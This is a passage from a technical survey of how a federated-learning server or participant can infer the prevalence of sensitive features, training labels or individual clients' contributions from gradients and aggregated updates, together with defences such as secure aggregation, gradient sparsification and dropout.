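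In one experiment, four clients trained a network on census data and an observer tried to infer each person's gender. When the model predicted income as a number, the gradient attack did no better than guessing once the client had more than 256 records, and the attack on the finished model's outputs did at least as well. When the model only classified people by income, the gradient attack was 71% accurate. Preliminary experiments suggested that the gradient attack works better for classification, where the output attack often does little more than guess gender from the income label. Which attack works better therefore seems to depend on the task, even with everything else fixed.

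The 14-point error in inferring shares from gradients, estimated earlier for the Adult census data, corresponds to about nine records on Suri and Evans's scale, close to the 8.8 they obtained from the full parameters of models trained on similar data. The comparison is rough because the first figure describes one batch of 128 records and the second describes the distribution behind 3,200 training records. The experiments also treated training labels differently. Suri and Evans kept the share of high earners constant, whereas Li and colleagues chose records by sex alone, so their batches with more women probably also contained fewer high earners. Some of the signal in their gradients may have come from this difference in income.

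No published study appears to have estimated the same property's prevalence at the same client from both gradients and queries, so the size of the gap is unmeasured. A fair test would save every update from one federated training run and give the same shadow data to two observers, one who sees the updates and one who can only query the finished model. Both would estimate the property's prevalence in the client's whole dataset. The test would also need to hold the mix of training labels constant.

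## When the sensitive feature is the training label

The hospitals' model predicts whether a patient will die, so an observer may want to infer a hospital's death rate rather than its share of women. The death rate is much easier to infer because a classifier's last layer has a separate output for each label, and the gradient of that output depends directly on how many records have the label. This matters most when the label is the sensitive part of the record, as in a model that predicts diagnoses.

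### The gradient of an output bias

Suppose the hospitals train a model to choose among four diagnoses. For patient $i$, the last layer computes a score $z_{i,c}$ for each diagnosis $c$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_{i,c} = \frac{e^{z_{i,c}}}{\sum_j e^{z_{i,j}}}$$

The usual loss for such a model is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct diagnosis $y_i$:

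$$\ell_i = -\log p_{i,y_i} = -z_{i,y_i} + \log \sum_j e^{z_{i,j}}$$

Its derivative with respect to $z_{i,c}$ is $p_{i,c} - 1$ if $c$ is the correct diagnosis and $p_{i,c}$ if it is not. Each score includes a bias, a parameter that the layer adds to the score for that diagnosis whatever the patient's measurements, so the derivative with respect to the bias is the same. Averaging over the batch gives

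$$g_c = \bar p_c - \alpha_c$$

where $\bar p_c$ is the mean probability that the model gives to diagnosis $c$, and $\alpha_c$ is the share of patients in the batch who have it. The mortality model has a single yes-or-no output, and the same calculation applies: the gradient of its output bias is the mean predicted risk minus the death rate in the batch.

### What the observer still has to estimate

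For a batch of 16 patients, a partly trained model might on average give the correct diagnosis a probability of 55% and each of the other three 15%.

| Diagnosis | Patients | Share | Mean predicted probability | Bias gradient | Patients, if the observer assumes a mean of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 8 | 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 6.4 |
| Heart failure | 5 | 0.3125 | 0.275 | −0.0375 | 4.6 |
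| Stroke | 2 | 0.125 | 0.2 | +0.075 | 2.8 |
| Sepsis | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.175 | +0.1125 | 2.2 |

The observer sees only the bias gradients, but to get the shares it also needs the mean predicted probabilities, which depend on records it can't see. If the model were untrained, it would give every diagnosis a probability of roughly 0.25, and the observer could estimate the shares by subtraction. This model has been trained, so assuming 0.25 makes the four diagnoses look more equally common than they are.

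An observer with shadow data can do better by running the model on patients whose diagnoses it knows. It finds that the model gives a diagnosis an average probability of 55% for patients who have it and 15% for those who don't. The mean predicted probability for a diagnosis is therefore $0.15 + 0.40\,\alpha_c$, so $g_c = 0.15 - 0.60\,\alpha_c$, and solving for $\alpha_c$ gives the correct counts. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (Chen and Vikalo, 2024) uses the general version of this method. It estimates how much probability the model gives to each label for records of every other label, then finds the set of shares that best fits the observed gradient.

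The method becomes fragile as the model improves. If the model gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 95%, the factor of 0.60 would fall to about 0.07. An error of 0.01 in the estimated mean probability would then shift an inferred share by 15 percentage points, compared with less than 2 points in the example.

The sign of the gradient can be used without such an estimate, but it can only show that a label is present. Predicted probabilities are always positive, so a negative entry means that the diagnosis is in the batch. A diagnosis may be present or absent if its entry is positive; stroke and sepsis are both present here, and both have positive entries. For a single record, exactly one entry is negative, and an early attack called iDLG uses it to identify the label. *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (2024) explains that the rule also works on the last layer's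 weights if the layer has no biases.

*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) shows that the sign of a label's gradient can mislead when the model is already accurate. The client held five sketches, each from a different one of ten possible classes, chosen because the model found them hard. The model confidently mistook the triangle for a line, which pushed the gradient for "line" to +0.0049, although the batch did contain a line. The gradient for "sun", which was absent, was +0.0038. Choosing the five lowest entries therefore picked "sun" instead of "line" and recovered only four of the five labels. A score that also used the size of the weight gradients recovered all five, but only when its weighting lay within a narrow range that a real observer would have to guess.

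### Label Leakage from Gradients

Wainakh, Ventola and colleagues (2022), in *User-Level Label Leakage from Gradients in Federated Learning*, turned the sign and size of these gradients into an attack that counts labels, Label Leakage from Gradients (LLG). It uses the last layer's weights, whose gradients are again products of errors and input features. If those features can't be negative, as with common activation functions such as ReLU, the sum of a label's weight gradients behaves much like its bias gradient. The observer then proceeds in three steps:

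1. For every label with a negative sum, count one record and remove the typical effect of one record from the sum.
2. Subtract an offset from each sum to correct for the probability that the model gives to the label when it is wrong.
3. Find the label with the lowest remaining sum, count another record and remove its effect. Repeat until the counts add up to the number of records.

An observer with only the gradients estimates one record's effect from the negative sums and ignores the offset. An observer who also has the model can estimate both the effect and the offset by feeding the model dummy images, such as all-black squares. The strongest version of the attack, LLG+, uses ten batches of real shadow images per label.

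Wainakh and colleagues tested the attack on four image datasets with batches of 1 to 128. Half the images in each batch had one label and a quarter had another. On an untrained model, the two weaker versions recovered every label in the smallest batches and at least about 77% in larger ones. Accuracy fell mostly before batches of 64, then levelled off. The first step is always correct, but it can count each label only once, so it covers less of a large batch. LLG+ stayed above 98% at every batch size. At that accuracy, the estimated share of any one label is off by at most two percentage points.

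The attack gets weaker as the model learns. In a test on handwritten digits with batches of eight, LLG and LLG+ still recovered more than 60% of the labels when the model was about 93% accurate, while random guessing recovered about 32%. Attack accuracy also fell, to between 55% and 90%, when the client ran ten local training steps on an untrained model before sending its update.

LLG depends on the features being non-negative. Chen and Vikalo ran LLG+ on a small untrained network whose features could be negative, and it recovered only 6% of the labels in batches of 32. Their own method, which uses the biases, recovered every label. It also worked better during training. With ten local epochs per update, it recovered about 80% of the labels when the model had reached 80% accuracy.

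All these methods assume that the client's records resemble the observer's. Perifanis and Pavlidis tested what happens when they don't, by giving one client eight sketches that were unusually hard for the model. The observer modelled the client's gradient as a mixture of average gradients from ordinary public sketches. It placed seven of the eight labels correctly, but a uniform guess would have scored 80%. A few confident mistakes by the model dominated the client's gradient, and the average gradients could not reproduce their effect.

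### From one batch to a client's whole dataset

Other attacks estimate the mix of labels across all of a client's data. *PPA* (2023) infers the most common label from how the client's model responds to each class. It was right 88% of the time for the most frequent facial expression in a user's photographs, and 78% of the time for the most-ordered products in a shopping dataset. *Decaf* (2024) estimates the proportion of every label from changes in the last layer, without interfering with training. Its test data include photographs of skin cancer.

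*Fed-Listing* tries to estimate label proportions for graph neural networks, which learn from records connected by links, such as papers that cite one another. These networks compute each record's features partly from its neighbours, so the gradient depends on the links as well as the labels. The observer is a passive server that trains a small neural network on the simulated federations described earlier, using shadow data 20% the size of the original dataset. The simulated clients have equal proportions of each label, random proportions, only one label, or no examples of some labels. The trained network then predicts a real client's label proportions from changes in the last layer of that client's model over 50 rounds.

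The target federations had ten clients. The table shows the fraction of a client's data that the attack assigned to the wrong label, calculated as half the sum of the absolute errors in the estimated label shares. *Decaf* is the passive attack used for comparison. *EC-LDA* (2025) is an active attack. The server shrinks the model's parameters before sending them to clients, which makes the last-layer calculation more accurate, but clients may notice the change.

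| Dataset and client | Fed-Listing | Random guess | Decaf | EC-LDA (active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, random mix | 9% | 24% | 40% | below 1% |
| PubMed, random mix | 5% | 29% | 41% | below 1% |
| Citeseer, random mix | 5% | 17% | 12% | below 1% |
| Amazon Computers, random mix | 11% | 53% | 48% | 4% |
| Cora, one label only | 64% | 89% | 68% | 0% |
| PubMed, one label only | 60% | 47% | 50% | 0% |
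| Citeseer, one label only | 84% | 81% | 65% | below 1% |
| Amazon Computers, one label only | 43% | 87% | 94% | 1% |

Fed-Listing is clearly the best passive attack on clients with a random mix of labels, but on clients with a single label it does worse than random guessing on two of the four datasets. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that it consistently beats the baselines, particularly on such clients. A single label should be the easiest case, because only that label's output bias has a negative gradient, so the poor results probably reflect a weakness of the trained attack rather than a lack of information in the updates.

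When the observer used artificially generated graphs as shadow data instead of real ones, the error for a random mix rose to between 14% and 36%. Using every layer's gradients usually made the attack worse than using the last layer's alone. It also made training far slower because the input was larger, growing on Amazon Computers from 4,800 numbers to almost three million.

The paper also tests three defences on the Cora dataset. Heavy random noise disrupted the attack, but the model's accuracy fell from 70% at the lowest noise level to 47% at the highest. Differential privacy, which limits each record's influence and adds noise, generally weakened the attack more at stricter settings but also reduced accuracy. Gradient compression struck a better balance between weakening the attack and preserving accuracy.

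### Detecting clients that contribute no data

A server can use the same estimates to protect a federation from free-riders, clients that send made-up updates to obtain the shared model without contributing. Free-riders typically add noise to the previous global model or update so that the result looks like ordinary training. *FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024) checks whether each update looks as if it came from a real dataset.

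In one version, the server uses LLG or Decaf to estimate each client's label mix in every round, then calculates two scores. The consistency score measures how much a client's estimated mix changes from one round to the next. The diversity score measures how closely the mix resembles a blend of the average client's mix and a uniform one. Mixes inferred from recycled, noisy updates tend to resemble this blend. The server flags any client whose score is more than one standard deviation from the mean. It needs no real shadow data because it estimates the attack's settings from images of random noise.

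With eight clients, one of them a free-rider, the diversity score achieved an F1 of 0.98 to 1.00 on images with 100 possible labels and 0.66 to 0.84 on images with ten. (F1 combines missed free-riders and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) The label estimates were less accurate with 100 labels, so detection does not depend on estimating each label's share accurately. More labels probably give the server more ways to distinguish a real dataset from a fabricated one.

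The server has to see each client's update to do this, so a federation that hides individual updates cannot run the check. Recasens and colleagues suggest using two servers, one that handles clients' identities and another that handles their updates. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) describes another constructive use, in which the server uses each client's output biases to estimate how unbalanced that client's labels are, then chooses which clients train next based on the estimates.

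### Why these results do not carry over to other properties

The attacks on labels work because the loss function fixes how the gradient depends on the label. At an untrained output, a record with the diagnosis contributes about one less to the bias gradient than a record without it, and the contributions otherwise vary little. The observer knows this before seeing any data. The mortality model has no output for sex, so to infer the proportion of each sex, the observer has to rely on shadow data and a signal that may be much weaker.

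LLG+ is off by at most about two percentage points for a label in one batch, while the six-bin attacks of Li and colleagues had estimated errors of 7 to 30 points for properties such as sex. The gap persists over many batches. If 30% of a hospital's patients have a diagnosis and the observer can count them exactly in 50 fresh batches of 16, the observer's estimate for the whole hospital has a standard error of 1.6 points, compared with 7.3 points for the weak signal in the earlier example.

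Label attacks also need much less shadow data. When Chen and Vikalo cut their shadow data from 100 records per label to five, accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points. Label attacks use gradients from the last layer, which can be a poor source of information about other features, as it was for gender in Feng and colleagues' speech models.

Even an observer who reconstructed the hospitals' records would still have to guess sex from the blood values, because the records no longer include it. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a passive attack that reconstructs 94% to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128, with the correct labels, from a single round of FedSGD. The attack also recovered a complete batch of 64 tabular records. An observer could count any property stored in records recovered this way.

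A label can reveal a related property indirectly, but the estimate is unreliable. Suppose 10% of women and 20% of men die in the observer's shadow data, and a hospital's gradients reveal a death rate of 16%. If the hospital's patients die at the same rates as those in the shadow data, 40% of them are women. But if both rates were two percentage points higher at the hospital, the same share of women would produce a death rate of 18%, and the observer would wrongly conclude that only 20% of the patients are women.

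## Local training, many clients and secure aggregation

Most of the experiments so far gave the observer one client's batch gradient, but many federated systems never expose one. Under FedAvg, a client sends the total change from many local steps. Other clients can recover only a combined update, and secure aggregation limits the server to the same. Prevalence still affects all these updates, but it is harder to measure or to trace to one client.

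### What local training does to the straight line

Suppose a client starts from the shared model $w_t$ and takes $S$ local steps of size $\eta$ on batches $b_1, \dots, b_S$. It then sends the update

$$u = -\eta \sum_{s=1}^{S} \nabla \ell(w_{(s-1)};\, b_s)$$

where $w_{(s)}$ is the client's local model after $s$ steps and $w_{(0)} = w_t$. If the steps are small, the local model barely moves, and every gradient in the sum is close to the one the client would have computed at $w_t$. The expected update is then

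$$\mathbb{E}[u] \approx -\eta S\,\big[\mu_0 + \alpha(\mu_1 - \mu_0)\big]$$

This is the same straight line as for a batch gradient, multiplied by $-\eta S$, a known factor that the server can divide out.

In one local pass, the client uses every record once, so its update reflects the hospital's whole dataset instead of a single batch. For a hospital with 800 patients, one FedAvg update covers as many records as 25 rounds of FedSGD with batches of 32. By the earlier calculation for a weak signal, that many records are enough to estimate the hospital's share of women to within about 7 percentage points.

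The line bends when local training moves the model far enough to change the gradients. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the client's mean gradient at $w_t$ and $H(\alpha)$ the matrix of second derivatives of its loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the model moves. To the next order of approximation,

$$\mathbb{E}[u] \approx -\eta S\, g(\alpha) + \frac{\eta^2 S(S-1)}{2}\, H(\alpha)\, g(\alpha)$$

Both $g(\alpha)$ and $H(\alpha)$ are averages over records, so each changes linearly with $\alpha$, but their product contains $\alpha^2$. This quadratic term grows faster than the linear term as the client takes more steps.

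For example, a model has a single parameter $w$, which starts at 0. Its loss is $2(w-1)^2$ for women and $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$ for men, so women's records pull $w$ towards 1 and men's pull it towards 0. Half of a hospital's patients are women, every batch has the same mix, and the step size is 0.05. The observer knows what update a hospital would send if its patients were all men or all women, and assumes that the update changes linearly with the share of women.

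| Local steps | Update, only men | Update, half women | Update, only women | Observer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 66% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 80% |

The estimate goes wrong because the loss curves four times as sharply for women as for men. If the curvature were equal, the line would stay straight in this example however long the client trained. Even with unequal curvature, the update keeps rising with the share of women, so an observer who knows the true curve can still recover the share. The observer can learn that curve by simulating local training on shadow hospitals of known make-up. This takes more computation, because each example requires a full round of local training instead of one backward pass.

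In practice, the drift may often be modest. In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed how practitioners configure federated learning and found that one local step and one local epoch (a full pass through the client's data) were the most common settings. They argue that too much local training would damage the shared model, so an update usually stays close enough to the true gradient to support an attack.

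More local training can help an attack on a feature that all of a client's records share. *Privacy Assessment of Federated Learning using Private Personalized Layers* (2021) inferred users' gender and body mass index from the updates they sent, and accuracy rose with the number of local epochs. But *No More Guessing* (2026) found that more local computation weakened an attack that reconstructs individual records, in a test where the client held 1,024 census records. Drift in the model could also create signals that resembled records the client didn't have. The results probably differ because the effect of a shared feature accumulates over local steps, while the traces of individual records blur together. Prevalence should behave more like a shared feature, though neither paper tested this.

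### Recovering attributes of records after a local epoch

Lyu and Chen (2021), in *A Novel Attribute Reconstruction Attack in Federated Learning*, attacked updates that a client sends only after a full local epoch. Their attack recovers a missing attribute of each record rather than estimating how common a value is across the records. In the main tests, the server knows everything else about the client's records, including the training labels. It guesses the missing values, computes the gradient the records would then produce, and adjusts its guesses until this gradient points in nearly the same direction as the client's update.

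In one test, the records were shopping histories covering 600 products, and the server tried to infer whether each customer had bought a particular product. The table compares the attack with an ordinary classifier that predicts the purchase from the customer's other purchases, without using the update. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Records held by the client | Attack on the update | Classifier trained on 1,000 public records |
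|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 82% |
| 100 | 100% | 85% |
| 500 | 92% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 82% |

With 1,000 records, the server gained almost no advantage from the update. These results also involve no drift, because each local epoch was a single gradient step on the client's whole dataset. When a client with 100 records used batches of eight instead, accuracy fell from 100% to 85% for this product and from 99% to 69% for another.

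Lyu and Chen also ran the attack in a federation of ten clients, where it was still 97% accurate for the first product with 100 records. The server could see the target's own update, so this test does not measure the effect of combining updates. The journal version, *Practical Attribute Reconstruction Attack Against Federated Learning* (2022), uses the recovered attributes to infer the same attribute for people whose records no client trained on.

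Counting the recovered values would be a poor way to estimate prevalence. Each extra record adds an unknown, so the attack becomes less accurate as the client's dataset grows, whereas a direct estimate of the share becomes more accurate. The attack also works only if the attribute is one of the model's inputs. Once the hospitals have deleted sex from their records, changing the guess about a patient's sex does not change the computed gradient.

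### How other clients dilute the signal

Suppose an observer sees only the average of the gradients from $K$ hospitals of equal size. The expected average is

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar g] = \mu_0 + \bar\alpha\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

where $\bar\alpha$ is the average of the hospitals' shares. If one hospital's share of women rises by 10 percentage points, $\bar\alpha$ rises by only $10/K$ points. The noise also falls, because the average covers $K$ times as many records, but only by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$. One hospital's signal therefore shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$ relative to the noise.

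To estimate the share at one hospital, the observer has to multiply the average by $K$ and subtract the shares of the others. If it knows only that those shares typically lie within $\tau$ of some known value, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\alpha_1) = \sqrt{\frac{K\,\big(1/d^2 + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big)}{km} + (K-1)\,\tau^2}$$

where $k$ is the batch size, $m$ the number of rounds and $d$ the gap between the groups in standard deviations. More rounds shrink the first term but not the second. The table uses the earlier example of 50 rounds with batches of 128, a gap of half a standard deviation and 30% women, and sets $\tau$ to 5 percentage points. All errors are in percentage points.

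| Hospitals in the average | Error for the average share | Error for one hospital, others' shares known | Error for one hospital, others' shares unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 5.7 | 12 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 11 | 25 |

An observer who ignored the gradients and guessed the typical share for every hospital would be off by only 5 points. With even two hospitals, the average is a less accurate estimate of each hospital's share than that guess, though combining the average with the guess would help a little. But the share across all the hospitals becomes easier to measure as more of them join.

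In practice, hospitals with more patients count for more in the average. The smallest hospital in the Brazilian network would contribute only 0.5% of the average. A hospital with half of the patients would contribute half, and the other hospitals would do little to hide its contribution.

Melis and colleagues measured dilution under FedSGD with 4 to 30 participants. They split face photographs evenly among the participants, but gave photographs with the property only to the observer and the target. With 12 participants, the attack still had an AUROC of about 0.8, and it weakened further as more joined. The observer subtracts its own gradient, which leaves the sum of the other 11. If the noise follows a bell curve, the $\sqrt{K}$ rule implies that an AUROC of 0.8 from 11 clients corresponds to 0.997 from one. This agrees well with the two-party tests on the same properties, which gave 1.0.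 For 30 participants, the rule predicts about 0.70.

Text can leak properties despite this dilution. When Melis and colleagues tried to detect a particular author's reviews, the AUROC for many authors remained high with 30 participants. If only one client's reviews contain a certain word, the other clients add exactly zero to that word's row in the embedding gradient. Averaging shrinks the row but adds no noise to it, so the observer can still see that it isn't zero.

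The results under FedAvg were less consistent. Melis and colleagues tested three and five participants, and each honest client made one pass through its data in ten batches before sending an update. In eight trials, 80% of the target's photographs showed a certain person, and in eight control trials no participant had photographs of that person. The attack's scores were much higher when the person was present for two of the four people they tested, but the attack failed for the other two. They suggest that a property may be undetectable if the network does not happen to separate the features associated with it.

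These tests are easier for the observer than the hospital example. No other honest client had the property, so any sign of it in the combined update pointed to the target. Every general hospital treats women, so the observer would learn nothing from detecting women in a combined update and would have to measure small differences in their share instead.

### An average guarantee

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, studied dilution with information theory. They proved an upper limit on how much the combined update in one round of FedSGD can reveal about one client's update. With $N$ clients and batches of size $B$, the limit has the form

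$$I \le \frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)B} + \frac{d^*}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $d^*$ is the number of independent directions in which gradients vary. For large $N$, both terms shrink roughly as $1/N$. This matches the calculation above, since for a weak signal in bell-shaped noise, information is proportional to the square of the signal-to-noise ratio. Their measurements showed a similar decline under FedAvg. With 20 clients training a small image network, the combined update revealed less than 5% of the information in a client's batch, though the leak grew with the number of rounds.

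The proof assumes that all clients draw their records from the same distribution, so the share of women would differ between hospitals only by chance. The limit therefore does not directly cover an observer who wants to know which hospital's patients are 30% women and which hospital's are 60%. Elkordy and colleagues note that the method could allow for different distributions, but the formula would become much more complicated.

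*Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) also objects that mutual information measures only the average leak and gives no worst-case guarantee. An author with an unusual vocabulary is an example of a worst case.

The number of clients that hide a target also falls if some of them cooperate with the server. If 15 of 21 hospitals told the server what they had sent, it could subtract their updates, and the target would be one of only six left in the sum.

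### Separating the clients again

In a typical secure aggregation protocol, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The server receives only masked updates, which look random, but the masks cancel when it adds the updates together.

This protection covers one round at a time. If different clients take part in different rounds, the server gets a series of equations with the clients' contributions as unknowns, and it may be able to solve them. So, Güler and colleagues (2021), in *Securing Secure Aggregation*, give an example with three clients who take part two at a time. Suppose these are hospitals A, B and C, and one gradient entry averages 0.3 for men and 0.8 for women, as in the earlier example. The server sees the sums

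$$g_A + g_B = 0.90, \qquad g_B + g_C = 1.15, \qquad g_A + g_C = 1.05$$

Adding the first and third equations and subtracting the second gives $2g_A = 0.80$, so $g_A = 0.40$, $g_B = 0.50$ and $g_C = 0.65$. A hospital's expected entry is $0.3 + 0.5\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is its share of women, so the shares are 20%, 40% and 70%. If each sum had an independent error of 0.02, each share would be off by about 3.5 percentage points.

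If all three hospitals took part in every round, the server would get the same equation each time and could not separate their contributions. But if one hospital misses a round, the server can work out that hospital's contribution by subtracting the sum without it from the sum with it. This calculation assumes that each hospital contributes the same amount every time, but the shared model changes between rounds, and so does every gradient.

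So and colleagues proved that when the server picks a fixed fraction of $N$ clients at random in each round, it can almost certainly recover every client's individual update after $N$ rounds, provided the updates stay constant. They propose restricting which clients may take part together, so that every sum the server can form covers groups of at least $T$ clients. The server could then learn at best the combined share of women at $T$ hospitals. A larger $T$ leaves fewer clients in each round and slows training.

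In *Gradient Disaggregation*, Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021) built an attack for a server that does not know which clients took part in each round. The server uses routine device statistics, such as how often each phone trained in every ten rounds, to work out who took part, then solves for each client's average update. In simulations where each client's update stayed constant, the attack correctly identified the participants among up to 1,024 clients. Under FedAvg, it treats the variation between a client's updates as noise.

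They also used it to try to detect a property. A network learned to recognise gender from photographs, and half of the target's 32 photographs showed people of a particular race. The attack on the combined update quickly lost accuracy as more clients joined, while the attack on the separated updates kept a high AUROC.

In these tests, however, the server kept the model frozen between rounds, which a passive observer can't do. Lam and colleagues also let the model train normally with a low learning rate, with each client holding 64 images and using batches of eight. The attack identified all the participants with up to two local epochs, 30% of them with four, and none with eight or more. With a learning rate ten times higher, it usually failed. A server that selects the clients already knows who took part, but the changing updates would still add error to its solution.

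### Recovering a few features instead of whole updates

Kerkouche and colleagues developed a passive attack called PROLIN that avoids reconstructing whole updates. An update has thousands of entries or more, and an attack that solves for each one adds up many small errors. PROLIN reduces each client's update to a single number that is relevant to the property:

1. In each round, the server computes updates on shadow data with and without the property and trains a logistic regression to tell them apart. The regression multiplies every entry of an update by a weight and adds up the results, which gives one number.
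2. The server applies the same weights to the combined update. Because the calculation is linear, the result is the sum of the numbers it would have obtained from the separate clients.
3. It uses the sums from all rounds to estimate an average number for each client, giving more weight to rounds in which the regression worked well.
4. It finds the assignment of the property to clients that best explains the sums, given how the number is distributed with and without the property in each round.

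With 300 rounds and 50 clients, step 3 has 300 equations for 50 unknowns. Solving for whole updates would require 50 separate unknowns for every entry.

Kerkouche and colleagues tested PROLIN on three image datasets with 50 clients. In each round, the server chose ten clients at random, and each made one local pass through its data before sending an update. The server knew which clients took part and held 10% of the training images as shadow data. It tried to identify the five clients that held a particular image, or the five sabotaging the model, either by reversing their updates or by training to increase the loss. The results are reported as F1 scores, and flagging every client would give an F1 of 0.18.

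PROLIN's worst score across the scenarios was 0.69, compared with 0.56 for an older method that reconstructs whole updates. In one test of finding an image, the older method reached 0.83 after 20 rounds and then dropped quickly, while PROLIN peaked at 0.79 after 120 rounds and was more stable. The older method did better in one test of finding clients that trained to increase the loss, scoring 1.0 to PROLIN's 0.76.

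PROLIN needed about two rounds per client, or 100 rounds with 50 clients. Larger federations were harder to attack. When the number of clients rose from 50 to 100 and then 200, the older method's score for finding saboteurs fell from 1.0 to 0.69 and then 0.21, while PROLIN's score fell less.

### What an estimate of prevalence would require

Kerkouche and colleagues tested only membership and misbehaviour, and their scores don't measure how well PROLIN could estimate a share. The method is well suited to it in principle, because the number it extracts changes almost linearly with prevalence when local training is light. In round $r$, let $f_{r,0}$ be the number that a client with only men would produce, and $f_{r,1}$ the number for a client with only women. The server can estimate both from shadow data. If $c_r$ clients of equal size take part and their combined update gives the number $F_r$,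 then

$$\sum_{i \text{ in round } r} \alpha_i \approx \frac{F_r - c_r f_{r,0}}{f_{r,1} - f_{r,0}}$$

Each round now gives an equation in the clients' shares of women. This would solve much of the problem that Lam and colleagues could not overcome when the model was not frozen. A client's update changes as the model trains, but its share of women stays the same, and the server recalibrates $f_{r,0}$ and $f_{r,1}$ in every round.

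The attack would have to replace PROLIN's yes-or-no answer with a share between 0 and 1. It would also need to account for differences in client size and for any nonlinearity caused by long local training. It could not use the max pooling and random forests of the earlier attacks, because neither is linear and the server could not split their results among clients.

Secure aggregation would still give some protection, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a server could use one client's update from a single round to estimate the share of that client's records with the sensitive feature, with an error of 20 percentage points that is independent between rounds. In a federation like the one in the PROLIN tests, each client takes part in about 60 of the 300 rounds. A server that saw those 60 updates separately could reduce the error to 2.6 points, but a server that saw only sums could reduce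 it to about 10. Under FedAvg, a client reuses the same records in every round, so part of the error would remain in both cases.

### Hospitals and phones

Federations of institutions and federations of personal devices, which researchers call cross-silo and cross-device, face different risks.

| | Hospitals | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | A few to several dozen | Thousands to millions |
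| Participation | Often all clients in every round | A random fraction, each client rarely |
| Updates from one client | One per round | Few, far apart |
| Dilution in a sum | Weak to moderate | Strong |
| Main route to one client's share | Individual updates, or a sum from which one hospital is missing | Individual updates, if the server can see them |
| What a client's data describe | Many patients | Often one person |

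The risk to hospitals depends first on whether their federation combines updates securely. Fan and colleagues found that most studies avoid cryptographic protection because of the computation it requires. They cite a review of 89 applications of federated learning in health care, most of which used no active defence against leakage; only six used differential privacy. Without secure aggregation, the server receives each hospital's update individually, so the results for a single visible client apply. The usual batch sizes were between 16 and 64, close to those in the experiments.

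If hospitals use secure aggregation, disaggregation is possible only when participation varies and training lasts long enough. The Brazilian network's five or so rounds would give at most five equations for 21 unknown shares. A longer project in which hospitals join late or miss rounds would be more exposed. Melis and colleagues simulated a late arrival under FedAvg by adding a third participant, whose photographs all showed one person, after 250 rounds. The attack's score for that person rose from about 0 to almost 1 right after the participant joined, so the timing linked the photographs to that participant.

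Disaggregation quickly becomes impractical for phones. If a million phones each held a different share, the server would need about a million rounds to separate them. The attack is a greater threat to federations of dozens to about a thousand clients that take part repeatedly over hundreds of rounds.

Removing clients' names from their updates protects clients less than adding the updates together does. The linking attack in *IntraShuffler* works even after clients have added noise. It relies on the server knowing roughly how much noise each client added and on clients' data differing from one another. The server still needs other information to identify a phone's owner.

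An observer can also use outside knowledge to work out which client a property belongs to. Hospitals in a federation usually know who the other members are, so signs of many obstetric patients in a combined update would point to the member with a maternity ward. Melis and colleagues similarly suggest that social networks could reveal which participant knows a person in the training photographs. They add that some leaks do harm even when nobody can trace them to a client.

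## Defences that change the gradient or the data

Secure aggregation mixes a client's update with others but leaves the update unchanged. A client can also change the gradient before sending it, or change the data used to compute it. Many of these methods began as ways to reduce communication or prevent overfitting, and researchers only later tested whether they hide information about the data.

### Sharing fewer gradients, and dropout

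A client can send only some of its gradient's entries, which gives the observer less information. Melis and colleagues tested this with two participants who trained a sentiment classifier on student reviews. They tried to detect the reviewers' region, their gender and whether the reviews were truthful from a single batch. The table gives the attack's AUROC.

| What the attack detected | 10% of entries shared | 50% shared | All shared |
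|---|---|---|---|
| Authors from the Antwerp region | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Authors' gender | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Truthfulness | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Hiding 90% of the gradient entries removed much less than 90% of the signal, and the AUROC for region fell only from 0.93 to 0.84. If every entry carried equal and independent information, sharing a tenth of them would have shrunk the gap between the groups by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$ and lowered the AUROC to about 0.68. The drop was probably smaller because the entries carry overlapping information. For example, a fully connected layer with 100 inputs and 50 neurons has 5,000 gradient entries for each record, but each entry is the product of one of 100 input features and one of 50 errors.

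Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's activations at each training step, mainly to prevent overfitting. In experiments by Melis and colleagues, more dropout made the attack stronger, even though it gives the observer fewer gradients from active neurons. When they raised the dropout probability from 0.1 to 0.7, the AUROC for detecting the Antwerp region rose from 0.94 to 0.99, while the model's own AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.86. They suggest that dropout forces the network to learn more informative features and makes the participants' updates differ more from one another.

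Another defence, tested on text, limits the model to common words. It partly protected individual reviews. When the vocabulary was cut from 4,000 words to 500, the precision of an attack that checks for a known review fell from 94% to 82%, but the model's AUROC also fell from 0.91 to 0.84. This defence would probably do less to hide how common a sensitive feature is, because a word such as "pregnancy" may be common enough to stay in the vocabulary.

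### Static and adaptive observers

These tests leave open whether the observer knows about the defence. Li and colleagues compare two kinds of observer. A static observer trains its attack on ordinary shadow gradients and then applies it to the defended gradient. An adaptive observer knows which defence the client uses and changes the attack only by applying that defence to its shadow gradients before training on them.

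The adaptive observer is more realistic in federated learning. The server usually supplies the training software, and the other clients run it too, so a defence that depends on secrecy will rarely work for long.

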